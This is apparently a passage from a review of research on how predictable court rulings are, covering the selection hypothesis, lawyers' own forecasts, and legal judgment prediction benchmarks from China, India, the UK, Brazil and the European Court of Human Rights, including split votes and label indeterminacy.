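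In this model, every case has a fixed right answer, and the parties go to trial because they misjudge the facts. As their estimates improve, fewer cases go to trial, and the share that plaintiffs win approaches 50% wherever the legal standard lies. Trial outcomes can therefore look random to someone who sees only the trials, even when the law is settled.

The evidence that trials are a selected group is stronger than the evidence that they are the close cases. Klerman and Lee describe a study in which experts reviewed medical malpractice claims. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, and those without one 23%. Weak claims were therefore overrepresented at trial, but weak claims are not necessarily close ones. A different theory predicts this pattern. If doctors know better than patients whether they made a mistake, those at fault accept settlement offers and those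 who did nothing wrong go to trial. Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that close cases are still more likely than others to reach trial if each side knows some but not all of the merits.

Joel Waldfogel reports in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (1995) that plaintiffs rarely win exactly half of all trials, though they come close where trials are rare. Chang found "strongly suggestive evidence" for the selection hypothesis in about half a million records from Taiwan. But Klerman, Lee and a colleague found that settlements and expected trial awards were almost identical in New York injury cases, which suggests little or no selection. The selection effect is probably real in most courts but much weaker than in the extreme version of the hypothesis, where only cases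 with even odds go to trial.

The data of Lera and colleagues include settled lawsuits, so they avoid one stage of this selection, though not the earlier stage, when people decide whether to sue. Their results only partly fit the model. Settlement is most common at low to intermediate entropy, where more than half of the documents come from settled cases, and this share falls to about a third among the least predictable cases. Under the model, the clearest cases should settle most often, but only about a quarter of their documents come from settled cases. The uncontested claims mentioned earlier may explain this, since bargaining theories assume that both sides take part.

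### Class actions forecast from the complaint

Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022), in *ClassActionPrediction*, gave their models only the complaint, which the plaintiff's lawyers write to open the lawsuit, before any court has looked at the dispute. They collected about 10,800 class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone with the same grievance, and sorted the outcomes into wins and losses for the plaintiff, which were almost equal in number. Their models predicted between 63 and 67% of the outcomes correctly.

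Final-year law students and legal experts at Darrow, the company that built the dataset, also predicted the outcomes of 200 complaints. They got 53% right overall and 60% right on the complaints they felt confident about. A model trained on about 6,900 other complaints scored 63% on all 200 and 67% on the confident subset. With 200 cases, the margin of error on the readers' overall score is about seven percentage points either way, so they may have done no better than chance.

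Semo and colleagues count every settlement as a win and every uncontested dismissal as a loss. These two outcomes make up 91% of the dataset, so no judge decided who was right in most of the cases. The experts' results therefore don't show that lawyers can't predict what courts will do. An uncontested dismissal may also hide a private settlement, so two plaintiffs who both received money could have opposite labels. The experts had to say whether the plaintiff would win or lose, and a lawyer who recognised a hopeless claim would have been marked wrong if the company paid to end it.

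The model could learn from thousands of examples which kinds of complaint usually end in a recorded settlement. In the one example the researchers examine closely, a complaint about unpaid overtime, the model relied most on the abbreviation for the federal wage statute. The benchmark therefore shows that a complaint contains some information about how a class action will end, but it provides little evidence of how well people or models can judge the merits.

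The model's probabilities were also better calibrated, with an average error of about 5 points, compared with 17.5 for the experts. But the experts rated their confidence from 1 to 5, so their figure depends on how the researchers converted those ratings to percentages.

### Lawyers' forecasts of their own cases

A lawyer working on a case has seen the client's documents, met some of the witnesses and perhaps heard the lowest offer the client would accept. If outcomes are hard to predict mainly because the court record leaves out information, that lawyer should predict them better than an outsider. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked American lawyers who expected a trial in six to twelve months to name the minimum result they would call a win and to estimate their chance of achieving it. The study then followed 481 of the cases to the end.

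The lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance on average and succeeded 57% of the time. They were only modestly overconfident on average, but their individual forecasts were a poor guide to who would succeed. Those who put their chances at 45% or lower gave an average of 27% and succeeded in 48% of cases. Civil lawyers who put their chances above 75% gave an average of 81% and succeeded in 63%. Average confidence was 54 points higher in the second group, but the success rate was only about 15 points higher, so forecasting 57% every time would probably have produced a better Brier score.

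Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as those with less experience. Asking some of the lawyers to list reasons they might fail before giving an estimate didn't help either. Their estimates averaged 64%, the same as the other lawyers'. Lawyers may be overconfident because they don't notice when they fall short. After the cases ended, 66% said they had achieved their goal, but only 57% had achieved the goal they originally wrote down. Two-thirds of those who fell short were pleased with the result.

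Each lawyer chose their own target, and most of the cases settled, so success depended partly on how ambitious the target was and on bargaining. The forecasts therefore don't measure how predictable courts are. They also don't show that private information is useless, because a lawyer may have it and still interpret it too optimistically. A neutral person with both sides' files might forecast much better than either lawyer.

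*Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) compared the last settlement offers in 2,054 California cases where talks had failed with what the judge, jury or arbitrator later awarded. In 61% of the cases the plaintiff got no more than the defendant had offered, and in 24% the defendant had to pay at least as much as the plaintiff had demanded. These misjudgments cost the plaintiffs an average of $43,100 and the defendants an average of $1.14 million.

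If the parties were equally good at forecasting, as Priest and Klein assumed, plaintiffs and defendants should have made mistakes about equally often. But the 61% is inflated because it includes plaintiffs who lost but had no offer they could have accepted. Rejecting an offer can also be a sensible gamble that fails, particularly for a plaintiff with a small chance of a very large award. The sample also leaves out lawyers whose forecasts were accurate enough to produce a deal, since it contains only disputes in which negotiations broke down, where at least one side was most likely to have been too optimistic.

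## Other national courts, and human experts on the same cases

How predictable a ruling looks also depends on which part the forecaster predicts. Chinese criminal judgments show this because each description of the facts is paired with several outcomes, including the charge and the length of the sentence. *CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) released 2.68 million of these cases, and researchers still test new models on them.

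### Naming the crime and setting the sentence

Xiao and colleagues tested three simple models on the facts sections of published judgments. The best model predicted the right charge in 97.6% of cases and the right class of prison term in 78.2%.

The score for charges is less impressive than it looks. The label is the charge on which the court convicted the defendant, so the model never has to predict whether anyone is guilty, and ten of the 202 charges cover 79% of the cases. The model's recall was only 21% when all charges were weighted equally, so it must have missed most cases of the rarer crimes. Other models soon did better on the rarer crimes. *Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest in which the best entry reached a macro F1 of 0.84 for charges. The organisers collected the 35,922 test cases after the teams had settled on their final models.

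The best score for sentences in that contest was 77.7 out of 100, but this is not an accuracy. The organisers measured the distance between the two sentences on a logarithmic scale:

d = |ln(actual months + 1) − ln(predicted months + 1)|

A forecast received full marks if d was at most 0.2 and four-fifths if d was at most 0.4. The score fell by another fifth for each further 0.2, reaching zero when d was above 1. If the court imposed 36 months, any forecast from 30 to 44 months received full marks, and a forecast of 13 months received a fifth.

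Later studies usually sort sentences into ten intervals and count a forecast as right only if it falls in the correct interval. On this measure, the best model in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) was right in 46% of the CAIL2018 cases they tested. A simple classifier that uses only word frequencies was right in 42%.

The two measures can score the same forecast differently. Suppose a model predicts eight months for a ten-month sentence and 11 years for a 15-year sentence. The contest would have given each forecast 0.8 points. Accuracy over ten intervals counts the first forecast as wrong, because a boundary lies at nine months. It counts the second as correct, because all sentences above ten years share one interval. A contest score of 78 and an interval accuracy of 46% could therefore describe models of similar quality.

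Prison terms are harder to predict than charges even when the same model predicts both and accuracy is the measure for both. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *AR-BENCH* that LADAN, a model from 2020, predicted 96% of charges and 59% of prison terms correctly on the larger version of CAIL2018. When they applied the same trained model to a newer collection of judgments, its accuracy on prison terms rose to 67%, but its macro F1 fell from 0.45 to 0.33. The newer collection probably contains more prison terms of the most common lengths, which the model predicts well, so the higher accuracy is not evidence that the courts had become more predictable.

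### When the missing information is a local rule

It may be premature to attribute the low scores to judges' discretion over sentences. Chen and colleagues describe a fraud case in which the sentencing range depended on a provincial rule. A man in Hunan province had cheated someone out of 50,000 yuan. Under the national criminal code, fraud involving a "large" amount carries up to three years in prison, and fraud involving a "huge" amount carries three to ten. The code does not define these amounts, but a notice from the Hunan High Court does, and 50,000 yuan counts as huge there. The man received the minimum of three years because he had confessed, repaid the money and obtained the victim's forgiveness.

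An earlier system that relied on statutes and past cases recommended one to two years. The word "huge" looks like open texture in Hart's sense to a forecaster who knows only the code, but the notice makes the rule precise.

Chen and colleagues trained a fairly small language model to search statutes, legal books, 10.7 million past judgments and 200 local sentencing guidelines while working through a case. Partway through training, it was right on 38% of a second set of Chinese cases, compared with 35% for a version that could search only statutes. The extra sources helped only a little, and the remaining errors need not all come from discretion.

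### Criminal, civil and administrative cases

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to other kinds of case with *ChJGBench*. They gave nine language models the opening sections and findings of fact from 3,462 Chinese judgments, asked them to write the rest, and scored the outcomes in the models' text. For amounts and prison terms, they calculated a closeness score by dividing the difference between the model's figure and the court's by the larger of the two, then subtracting the result from one. A forecast of 30 months for a 36-month sentence scores 0.83.

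| What the model had to predict | Best score | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge | 0.98 | F1 |
| Prison term or other main punishment | 0.79 | Closeness |
| Criminal fine | 0.61 | Closeness |
| Civil claim upheld, partly upheld or rejected | 0.83 | Macro F1 |
| Payment ordered in a civil case | 0.76 | Closeness |
| Claim against a public authority upheld, partly upheld or rejected | 0.85 | Macro F1 |
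| Payment ordered in an administrative case | 0.44 | Closeness |

Eight of the nine models scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on charges, so this task now hardly distinguishes good models from better ones. Scores were lowest for payments in administrative cases, but they combine errors about the amount with errors about whether the claim would succeed. Hu and colleagues calculated these scores only for cases in which the court ordered a payment, so a model that expected the claim to fail also scored zero for the amount.

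The models were much worse at identifying the statutory provisions that the court cited than at predicting who won. In administrative cases, the best F1 for the provisions was 0.58. A model can evidently get the result right without finding the court's legal grounds, which is another reason not to treat a high score on outcomes as proof that the law settled the case.

None of these scores measures forecasting, because the findings of fact come from the finished judgment and the models may have seen some of the judgments, which date from 2019 to 2024, in training. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested.

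### What a human score can prove

Researchers can give legal experts the same text as a model to help determine whether the model's low score is due to its own limitations. The highest accuracy possible from the text is at least as high as the experts' accuracy. If experts get 70% of cases right and a model gets 60%, at least ten percentage points of the model's error were avoidable, apart from sampling error. If the experts also get 60%, the highest possible accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, because the text may lack necessary facts or the experts may lack the skill to use the facts it contains.

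This reasoning holds only if the experts used no information beyond what the model had. In practice, they also know how courts usually behave, and some may remember the case. Their score is therefore a minimum for what can be achieved with the text and that knowledge combined.

Li and colleagues planted errors in Chinese judgments, such as a sentence outside the legal limits, and asked people and a language model, Qwen3-Max, to correct a sample of 150. People did better, with a macro F1 of 0.70 compared with the model's 0.54, so the model had failed to use available information.

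Semo and colleagues' test of outcome prediction on American class actions has three counterparts in other countries. *ILDC for CJPE* (Malik, Sanjay and colleagues, 2021) used cases from the Supreme Court of India, *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (Xie, Steffek and colleagues, 2024) used UK Employment Tribunal cases, and *Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals* (de Menezes-Neto and Clementino, 2022) used appeals from Brazil's federal small claims courts.

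| Test | Who the people were | What they read | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | A law professor and law students, five in all | The judgment without its closing statement of the decision | 94% accuracy | 78% |
| Xie and colleagues | Two PhD candidates specialising in employment law | About 120 words on the facts and claims, taken from the judgment | 69% accuracy | 62% |
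| de Menezes-Neto and Clementino | Five federal judges and 17 court clerks | The lower court's decision | 0.13 correlation | 0.37 |
| Semo and colleagues | Law students and a company's legal experts | The complaint | 53% accuracy | 63% |

In these four tests, people beat the models when they read text the deciding court had written, and lost to them when they read text from before the ruling.

### Indian experts who read the court's reasoning

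The 94% is the highest human score in the table, but it is the least informative about forecasting, because the experts read nearly all of the court's argument before predicting the outcome. Malik and colleagues removed the final sections of each judgment, which state whether the appeal succeeded, but left in the court's own reasoning. They also asked the experts to mark the sentences that explained the outcome, with the top rank for those leading directly to the decision.

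The same material also improved the models' predictions. One model, limited to 512 words or word pieces at a time, correctly predicted 58 to 67% of cases, depending on which part of the document it received. It was most accurate when given the end.

Each expert got between 50 and 55 of the 56 cases right. Malik and colleagues suggest that the misses may reflect the subjectivity of legal decisions, but when they reviewed the cases, they mostly blamed confusing language. In a case from 1962, for example, one sentence seems to refer to an earlier appeal that the Court had accepted, while the Court rejected the request in this case. A reader who mixes up the two has misread the case, even though the law may have been clear. The gap between the experts' 94% and the model's 78% is approximate, because the model's score comes from a larger set of 1,517 cases.

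Other benchmarks have the same problem in a stronger form. *Predicting Brazilian Court Decisions* (2022) reports an F1 of about 80% on 4,043 cases from one court. Semo and colleagues point out that its input was the whole case description, which judges or clerks write and which usually includes the ruling. They say the same of a French benchmark with about 127,000 supreme court cases, and think this may explain its high scores. A Swiss benchmark of about 85,000 decisions used only the court's summary of the facts, so comparing its scores with the French ones cannot show whether Swiss courts are less predictable.

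*Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) tries to fix the Indian data. A program first labels each sentence by its role in the judgment, and the models then receive the facts together with the statutes and precedents. These inputs are closer to what a lawyer has before the ruling, but the court chose which precedents to discuss, and that choice can hint at the result. *Vichara* (2026), a newer system that predicts and explains Indian appeals, still uses the original 56 cases as one of its two tests. As long as those documents include the court's reasoning, matching the experts on them shows that a model can read well, not that it can forecast.

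### Employment experts and the cases they doubted

The two PhD candidates in the British study had much less information. They worked from facts and claims that GPT-4 had extracted from each judgment. The extracts left out the outcome but may still have leaked some information about it. The candidates could look up the law but not the case itself. They had to choose between "claimant wins", "loses", "partly wins" and "other" for 1,371 cases. Always answering "loses" would have been right 45% of the time.

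The experts' seven-point lead shows that T5, the best model, missed usable evidence. GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, got about 54% right. Some of the experts' errors came from gaps in the extracts. A worker claiming disability discrimination may first need a ruling that they are legally disabled. They can win that ruling and later lose the claim, and the extract may not show which of the two decisions the tribunal was making. The extract may also omit that a claim was filed too late.

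When Xie and colleagues counted partial wins as wins, the experts' accuracy rose from 69% to 81%, though their answers and the texts were the same, and T5's rose from 62% to 72%. Most of the improvement came from the question becoming easier, since a constant guess would now have been right 54% of the time.

The experts also marked the cases they were unsure about. On those cases, they were right 48% of the time and T5 was right 54% of the time. This comparison is a little unfair to the experts because it includes only cases they were unsure about. But they marked these cases before learning the results, so a forecaster could follow the experts when they are confident and T5 when they are not. If the experts were unsure about one case in five, this rule would be right about one percentage point more often than the experts alone. The highest achievable accuracy on these short texts is therefore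 probably above 69%, though the experiment cannot show how far above.

A single expert is an unreliable measure of how well experts can predict. The two candidates gave the same answer in roughly two-thirds of cases, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect. Several experts voting together might have done better, as the majority vote of the law professors and lawyers did when predicting Supreme Court decisions in 2002. Humans outperformed the models in this study, but trained models beat law PhD students in Watson and colleagues' later study of the same tribunal.

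### Brazilian judges and clerks

The Brazilian study is the most realistic of the four, and its experts were the most experienced, with an average of 11 years in the federal courts. Most cases in these courts concern social security or welfare benefits. Panels of three judges hear the appeals and uphold the first decision 79% of the time. The experts and the models read only the first decision, which is written before the losing side decides whether to appeal. De Menezes-Neto and Clementino trained their models on 612,961 appeals decided up to March 2018 and tested them on later ones.

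Because always answering "affirm" would be 79% accurate, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient instead:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and TN are the numbers of correctly predicted reversals and affirmances, FP is the number of affirmances mistaken for reversals, and FN is the number of reversals missed. Perfect forecasts score 1 and random ones about 0.

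If panels reverse 21 of 100 appeals, a forecaster who picks 21 appeals at random as likely reversals would find four or five of the real ones. With the same number of picks, the experts' score of 0.13 corresponds to finding six or seven, and the best model's 0.37 to finding ten or eleven. A forecaster who matched the model would predict only 79 of the 100 outcomes correctly, the same as someone who always answered "affirm", but would be far more useful to a client deciding whether to appeal.

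The model's score in de Menezes-Neto and Clementino's study shows that the first decision could help predict the outcomes of these appeals, which would have looked almost unpredictable if only the experts had been tested. The best achievable score may be higher still. The model was trained on far more appeals than any judge could read in a career, and it may have learned which kinds of decision the panels tended to reverse. The experts were volunteers who assessed between five and 56 appeals each, and only one expert read each appeal, so the study cannot show whether they would have agreed with one another. Neither the experts nor the model saw the arguments made on appeal, which the three judges would have.

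## Split votes, reversals and judges' own ratings of difficulty

Judges on a panel have the whole case file and the arguments of both sides, which the experts in the previous tests lacked. Split votes therefore seem to be a direct way to measure how much of a model's error comes from cases on which informed people disagree.

### Split votes at Strasbourg

At the end of each judgment, the European Court of Human Rights reports how its judges voted on each article, in a phrase such as "by nine votes to eight". Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, wrote a program to collect these votes for about 11,000 cases. The dataset pairs each case with each article the applicant invoked, and the judges split on about 7% of the 17,604 pairs. In roughly 60% of the split Chamber votes, one judge dissented from the other six.

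A lone dissent is weak evidence that the law was unclear. Earlier research that Xu and colleagues cite found that the accused state's own judge dissents more often than the other judges when the Court finds a violation.

The researchers also looked for features of a case that go with wider disagreement, measured by the entropy of the vote. With natural logarithms, the entropy of a 6–1 vote is 0.41 and that of a 4–3 vote is 0.68. Average entropy was 0.51 when the accused state had a strong democratic reputation and 0.48 otherwise. In cases about inhuman treatment, it was 0.62 for applicants whom the Court regarded as vulnerable and 0.50 for the rest. Xu and colleagues conclude that disagreement comes mainly from the social and political context of a case, and less from uncertainty about legal norms.

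The evidence for this is weak. The first difference is tiny, and the test statistic for the second (1.89) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, not the 0.006 they report. To represent legal uncertainty, they used the Court's annual list of "key cases", which often raise new legal questions, and found slightly less disagreement in those cases than in others. But the Court picks its key cases after deciding them, and experts the researchers consulted suggest that it prefers cases on which its judges agreed.

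### How a model did on split and unanimous votes

Xu and colleagues trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on legal texts, to predict which of the invoked articles the Court had found violated. The model's input was the facts section and the list of those articles. The test cases dated from 2017 to 2019, later than the training cases.

| | Unanimous | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Test pairs | 1,463 | 112 |
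| F1 | 0.693 | 0.537 |
| Average gain from reading the case | 0.77 bits | −0.12 bits |

The last row measures how hard the pairs were for the model. The researchers trained a second copy on blank inputs, so that it could learn only how common each outcome was, and compared the probabilities that the two copies gave to the actual ruling:

gain = log₂(probability after reading the case) − log₂(probability from the blank input)

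The gain is one bit if reading the case raises the probability of the actual ruling from 45% to 90%, and minus one bit if it lowers the probability from 60% to 30%. On the split votes, the average gain was slightly negative, meaning that reading the case made the model's predictions slightly worse.

Some of the difference in F1 could arise because violations are more common in one group than in the other. Suppose a model recognises 80% of violations and 60% of non-violations in both groups. If violations make up 80% of one group and 50% of the other, its F1 for violations will be 0.84 in the first and 0.73 in the second. The gain in bits compares each prediction with what the base rates alone would give, so it is better evidence that split votes were harder for the model.

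The difficulty scores had no detectable correlation with how divided the judges were. Among the 112 split pairs, the correlation between the gain and the entropy of the vote was −0.07, but with so few pairs, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.12. Most of the votes had just one dissenter, so the entropy varied little, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

By contrast, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* reports that language models are less certain about questions on court opinions when human annotators agree less about the answers. People and models in that experiment read the same opinions and answered the same questions, whereas the Strasbourg judges studied the whole file before voting and LegalBERT saw only the facts. The relation between split votes and difficulty of prediction also varies by court. In the term Stiglitz studied, 6–3 decisions of the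 US Supreme Court were as easy to predict as unanimous ones.

### Most of the errors are in unanimous cases

Open disagreement among the judges cannot explain most of the model's errors. The split votes were harder, but they made up only 7% of the test pairs, and leaving them out raises the model's F1 only from 0.680 to 0.693. If the model had done no better than a coin toss on the 112 split pairs, it would have got 56 wrong. For those to be most of its errors, it would have had to make fewer than 56 mistakes on the 1,463 unanimous pairs, an error rate below 4%. An F1 of 0.693 is far too low for that, because violations are common in these data.

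Another possible explanation is that LegalBERT, a small model by current standards, was too weak. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested two much newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 200 Strasbourg cases, half of them violations. The score was the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen violation a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-violation, so guessing would score 0.5. Claude scored 0.83, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85, and a simple classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.84.

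The language models can follow a legal argument and may have read some of the judgments in training, so it is surprising that they ranked the cases no better than word counts did. But equal scores do not necessarily mean that all three models had reached the ceiling. The word-frequency classifier had learned from 9,000 labelled cases, and Santosh and colleagues showed that a similar collection contained many cues with no legal relevance. The language models received no labelled examples. The classifier and the language models may therefore have got different cases right, in which case combining them would work better than using either alone.

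### What a unanimous vote can hide

A unanimous vote is also weaker evidence of a clear case than it seems. If seven judges voted independently and each was 90% likely to find a violation, all seven would find one only 48% of the time. For 93% of votes to be unanimous, each judge would have to be about 99% likely to reach the same answer. So either nearly every case looks clear to nearly every judge, or the judges do not vote independently.

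There are two reasons to suspect the second. Under the Convention, a three-judge committee can give judgment only if it is unanimous, so any committee judgment in the data is unanimous. Chambers vote after deliberating in private, and a panel that began divided four to three may finish united. A shared outlook probably matters less at Strasbourg than in national courts, because the judges come from 46 countries.

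Judges may vote for a ruling they disagree with because writing a dissent takes time and can annoy colleagues. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011) call this "dissent aversion" in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*. In the US federal courts of appeals, they found fewer dissents where caseloads were heavier, and more where a circuit's judges were more numerous and ideologically diverse. Heavy caseloads may include more routine appeals, which would also reduce dissent, but a judge's workload does not affect whether the law settles a particular case.

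Some courts don't publish individual votes. The Swiss court that hears asylum appeals sits in panels of three and reports only the collective decision, so a dataset of its rulings would record no disagreement. *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions* describes a statistical method for inferring each judge's views from the panels they sat on. It estimates that the presiding judge's view decided the outcome in 45% of this court's cases, whatever the majority thought.

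Customs of dissent also change over time. Above the Law, a legal news site, calculates that at least one justice dissented in 61% of US Supreme Court cases since 1942, compared with 38% of all cases since 1850. The share was 73% in the term that began in 2021 and 51% in the next, although eight of the nine justices were the same. The cases differed from term to term, but American law is unlikely to have become so much less clear in the 1940s, or so much clearer in 2022.

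Hidden disagreement would have to be very common to account for the model's errors. If LegalBERT was wrong about a quarter of the unanimous pairs, it made 366 errors on them. When a ruling is equally likely to go either way, the best forecaster is wrong half the time, so explaining all 366 errors this way would take at least 732 such pairs, half of the unanimous total. Some of the unanimous rulings probably could have gone either way, but an incomplete input and a limited model are more plausible explanations for most of the errors.

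### Training on the judges' votes

Models normally learn from the ruling alone, so a 4–3 vote for a violation and a 7–0 vote get the same label. A soft label keeps the division by giving the share of people who chose each answer. After a 6–1 vote, the label is 86% "violation" and 14% "no violation". Training then minimises

loss = −(share for violation × ln p + share against × ln(1 − p))

where p is the model's probability of a violation. With the ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as p approaches 100%. With the soft label for a 6–1 vote, it is lowest at 86%, where it equals 0.41, and a more confident answer of 95% raises it to 0.47.

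Xu and colleagues retrained their model on these vote shares. They also tried temperature scaling, which makes a trained model less confident by dividing its log-odds by a constant, without retraining it. They compared the model with the judges by measuring the distance between its probability of a violation and the share of judges who voted for one.

| | Ordinary training | Vote shares | Temperature scaling |
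|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the votes, unanimous pairs | 0.251 | 0.247 | 0.372 |
| Distance from the votes, split pairs | 0.410 | 0.407 | 0.283 |
| Calibration error, all pairs | 0.238 | 0.223 | 0.030 |
| F1, split pairs | 0.537 | 0.462 | 0.537 |

Training on vote shares barely improved the match with the judges, and it lowered F1. However, this was a poor test of soft labels because only 960 of the 14,513 training pairs had split votes. For the other 93%, the soft label was identical to the ordinary one, so the model had few examples from which to learn what divides the judges. Soft labels may work better on data where disagreement is common.

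Temperature scaling nearly eliminated the calibration error, but only by making all of the model's forecasts less confident. At the constant Xu and colleagues chose, 5.5, a 99% forecast becomes a 70% one. This moved the forecasts closer to the judges' votes on split pairs but further from their votes on unanimous ones.

The two goals conflict whenever the forecaster has less information than the judges. A model that is right about 70% of the time on a certain kind of case should assign its predictions a 70% probability, even if the judges are always unanimous in such cases, because their votes measure only their own disagreement and not the model's lack of information. A vote share also differs from the probability of the ruling, since a majority decision is usually more predictable than any one judge's vote. A model that reproduced the vote share perfectly could therefore be much too uncertain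 about the outcome.

### Rulings that a higher court might have changed

Courts can also disagree with each other, as when a higher court reverses a lower one on much the same dispute. But reversals, unlike split votes, reveal disagreement only in cases that someone appealed. Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases, the losing side appeals in 100, and the higher court reverses 21. If every case had been appealed, the reversal rate could have been anywhere from 2.1%, if the higher court had upheld the other 900 rulings, to 92.1%, if it had reversed them all.

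Reversal rates vary greatly for this reason. The US Supreme Court, which picks its own cases, reversed the lower court in 73% of the cases in Stiglitz's test, while the Brazilian appeal panels reversed in 21% of theirs. Neither figure measures how often the lower courts' other rulings would have been upheld on appeal.

Steging and Zbiegień treat this as a problem with the labels used in training. At Strasbourg, the Grand Chamber is the Court's highest authority and can reconsider a Chamber's decision, but most Chamber cases never reach it. If the aim is to predict what the Grand Chamber would decide, the label of an ordinary Chamber case is unknown. They call this label indeterminacy and distinguish it from legal indeterminacy. A case the Grand Chamber never heard lacks a known label even if the law dictates one answer, and a Grand Chamber ruling provides a label even if the law leaves the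 question open.

The study tested nine ways of labelling Chamber cases, using judgments on the right to a fair trial. The data contained 5,902 Chamber cases but only 191 from the Grand Chamber. The study trained models on judgments from before 2015, tested them on later ones, and measured their performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which random guessing scores about zero.

| Treatment of Chamber cases in training | Score on 34 Grand Chamber cases | Score on 871 Chamber cases |
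|---|---|---|
| Keep the Chamber's ruling | −0.05 | 0.14 |
| Leave the cases out | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Leave them out, and give more weight to Grand Chamber cases that resemble them | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Copy the ruling from the most similar Grand Chamber case | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Enter each case seven times, once with each judge's vote | −0.06 | 0.16 |
| Use the share of judges who voted for a violation | 0.02 | 0.14 |
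| "Violation" if any judge voted for one | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| "No violation" if any judge voted against one | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The models trained on Chamber rulings had some success with other Chamber rulings but none with the Grand Chamber's. Those trained only on Grand Chamber rulings showed the opposite pattern. The two bodies may decide differently, but 34 cases are too few to establish this. Random guessing on a test of that size would score above 0.17 or below −0.17 about a third of the time. The two highest scores came from models trained on 116 cases at a time, whose results varied widely from one training set to another.

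The two sets of cases also differ in ways unrelated to the judges' views. The Court found a violation in 47% of the Grand Chamber test cases and 70% of the Chamber ones. More than half of the Grand Chamber training cases were too long for the model, so the researchers cut the middle of those cases.

The effect on individual forecasts is better evidence that the labels matter. For one ordinary Chamber case, the average predicted probability of a violation was 2% from models trained only on unanimous cases and 93% from models trained on labels that counted a case as a violation if even one judge voted for one. Steging and Zbiegień do not recommend any of the nine methods, because each rests on an assumption that nobody can check. Nearly all other benchmarks use the Chamber's own ruling, which means assuming that the Grand Chamber would always have agreed.

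Bail decisions show the difference between the two kinds of indeterminacy more clearly. Whether a defendant would have come to court if released is a factual question that requires no legal theory, but nobody learns the answer if the judge refuses bail. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), Steging and Zbiegień used 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania to predict who would fail to appear. One labelling method assumed that all the detained defendants would have appeared, and another assumed that none would. The choice of method sometimes changed the predictions more than the choice of model type did. All the methods scored between 0.10 and 0.11 on defendants whose behaviour was known, so the test gave almost no reason to prefer one assumption over another.

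### How many cases are easy?

Many judges say that hard cases are rare, about one in ten. They have a motive to say so, because the public expects them to apply existing law, and in a hard case they may have to make new law. The extreme version of the selection hypothesis predicts that most of the cases judges decide are hard.

We cannot tell from dissent rates which of these views is right. In *How Many Cases Are Easy?*, Fischman (2021) points out that neither dissents nor the gap between the votes of Democratic and Republican appointees relates directly to the share of easy cases. Three like-minded judges may agree in a hard case, and a judge who dissents in an easy one may be wrong. Fischman therefore starts from the single premise that reasonable judges should not disagree in easy cases. If they do, at least one of them has made a clear error.

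Invented figures show how this premise can be used. Two judges each receive a random selection of appeals from the same pool, and one grants 60% of them while the other grants 20%. Had both decided the whole pool, they would have disagreed about at least 40% of it. Each of those disagreements involves either a hard case or a clear error, so

share of hard cases + first judge's clear errors + second judge's clear errors ≥ 40%

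If each judge makes clear errors in 1% of appeals, at least 38% of appeals must be hard. If only 10% are hard, the two judges' error rates must add up to at least 30%. The data rule out some combinations of error rates and the share of hard cases, but they don't show which of the remaining combinations is correct.

Fischman applied the approach to two American appeals courts. In asylum appeals in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, the judges disagreed so widely that hard cases, clear errors or both must be common. In labor and environmental cases in the D.C. Circuit, the votes were consistent with 90% of cases being easy and 1% of decisions being clear errors. The judges' estimate could therefore be right for the D.C. Circuit, but the votes are also consistent with a larger share of hard cases on which the judges happened to agree.

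Averages can also hide disagreement. Two judges who each grant 40% of appeals may grant them to different people, and only their votes on the same cases would show this. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes research by Henrik Sigstad that used more than 2,900 cases in which judges voted together, from five settings including the US Supreme Court and an appeals court in São Paulo. Sigstad examined whether such disagreements distort studies that compare randomly assigned judges, and the school presents the results as grounds for continuing to use that method.

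A case can also be easy for judges but hard to predict. Saka built a system that decided a Strasbourg case only when it was confident enough and passed the rest to a person. It was right in 96.8% of the cases it decided, but its published error rates imply that it decided only about one case in six. By contrast, the judges in Xu and colleagues' data were unanimous on 93% of the questions.

### Asking judges how hard a case is

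Researchers can also ask people how difficult they find a case. Sheppard and colleagues (2026) did this in two studies, one with laypeople and one with judges, and compared the ratings with how each group's votes split. On average, the more lopsided the vote, the easier the majority found the case and the harder the minority found it.

These results suggest that a judge who finds a case unusually difficult may have reached an answer that almost everyone else would reject. Perhaps such judges sense the strength of the arguments against them, though the correlation alone does not establish why they find the case hard. The usual assumption is instead that a case feels hard when the arguments are evenly balanced, so a judge who struggles with it might expect colleagues to divide about equally.

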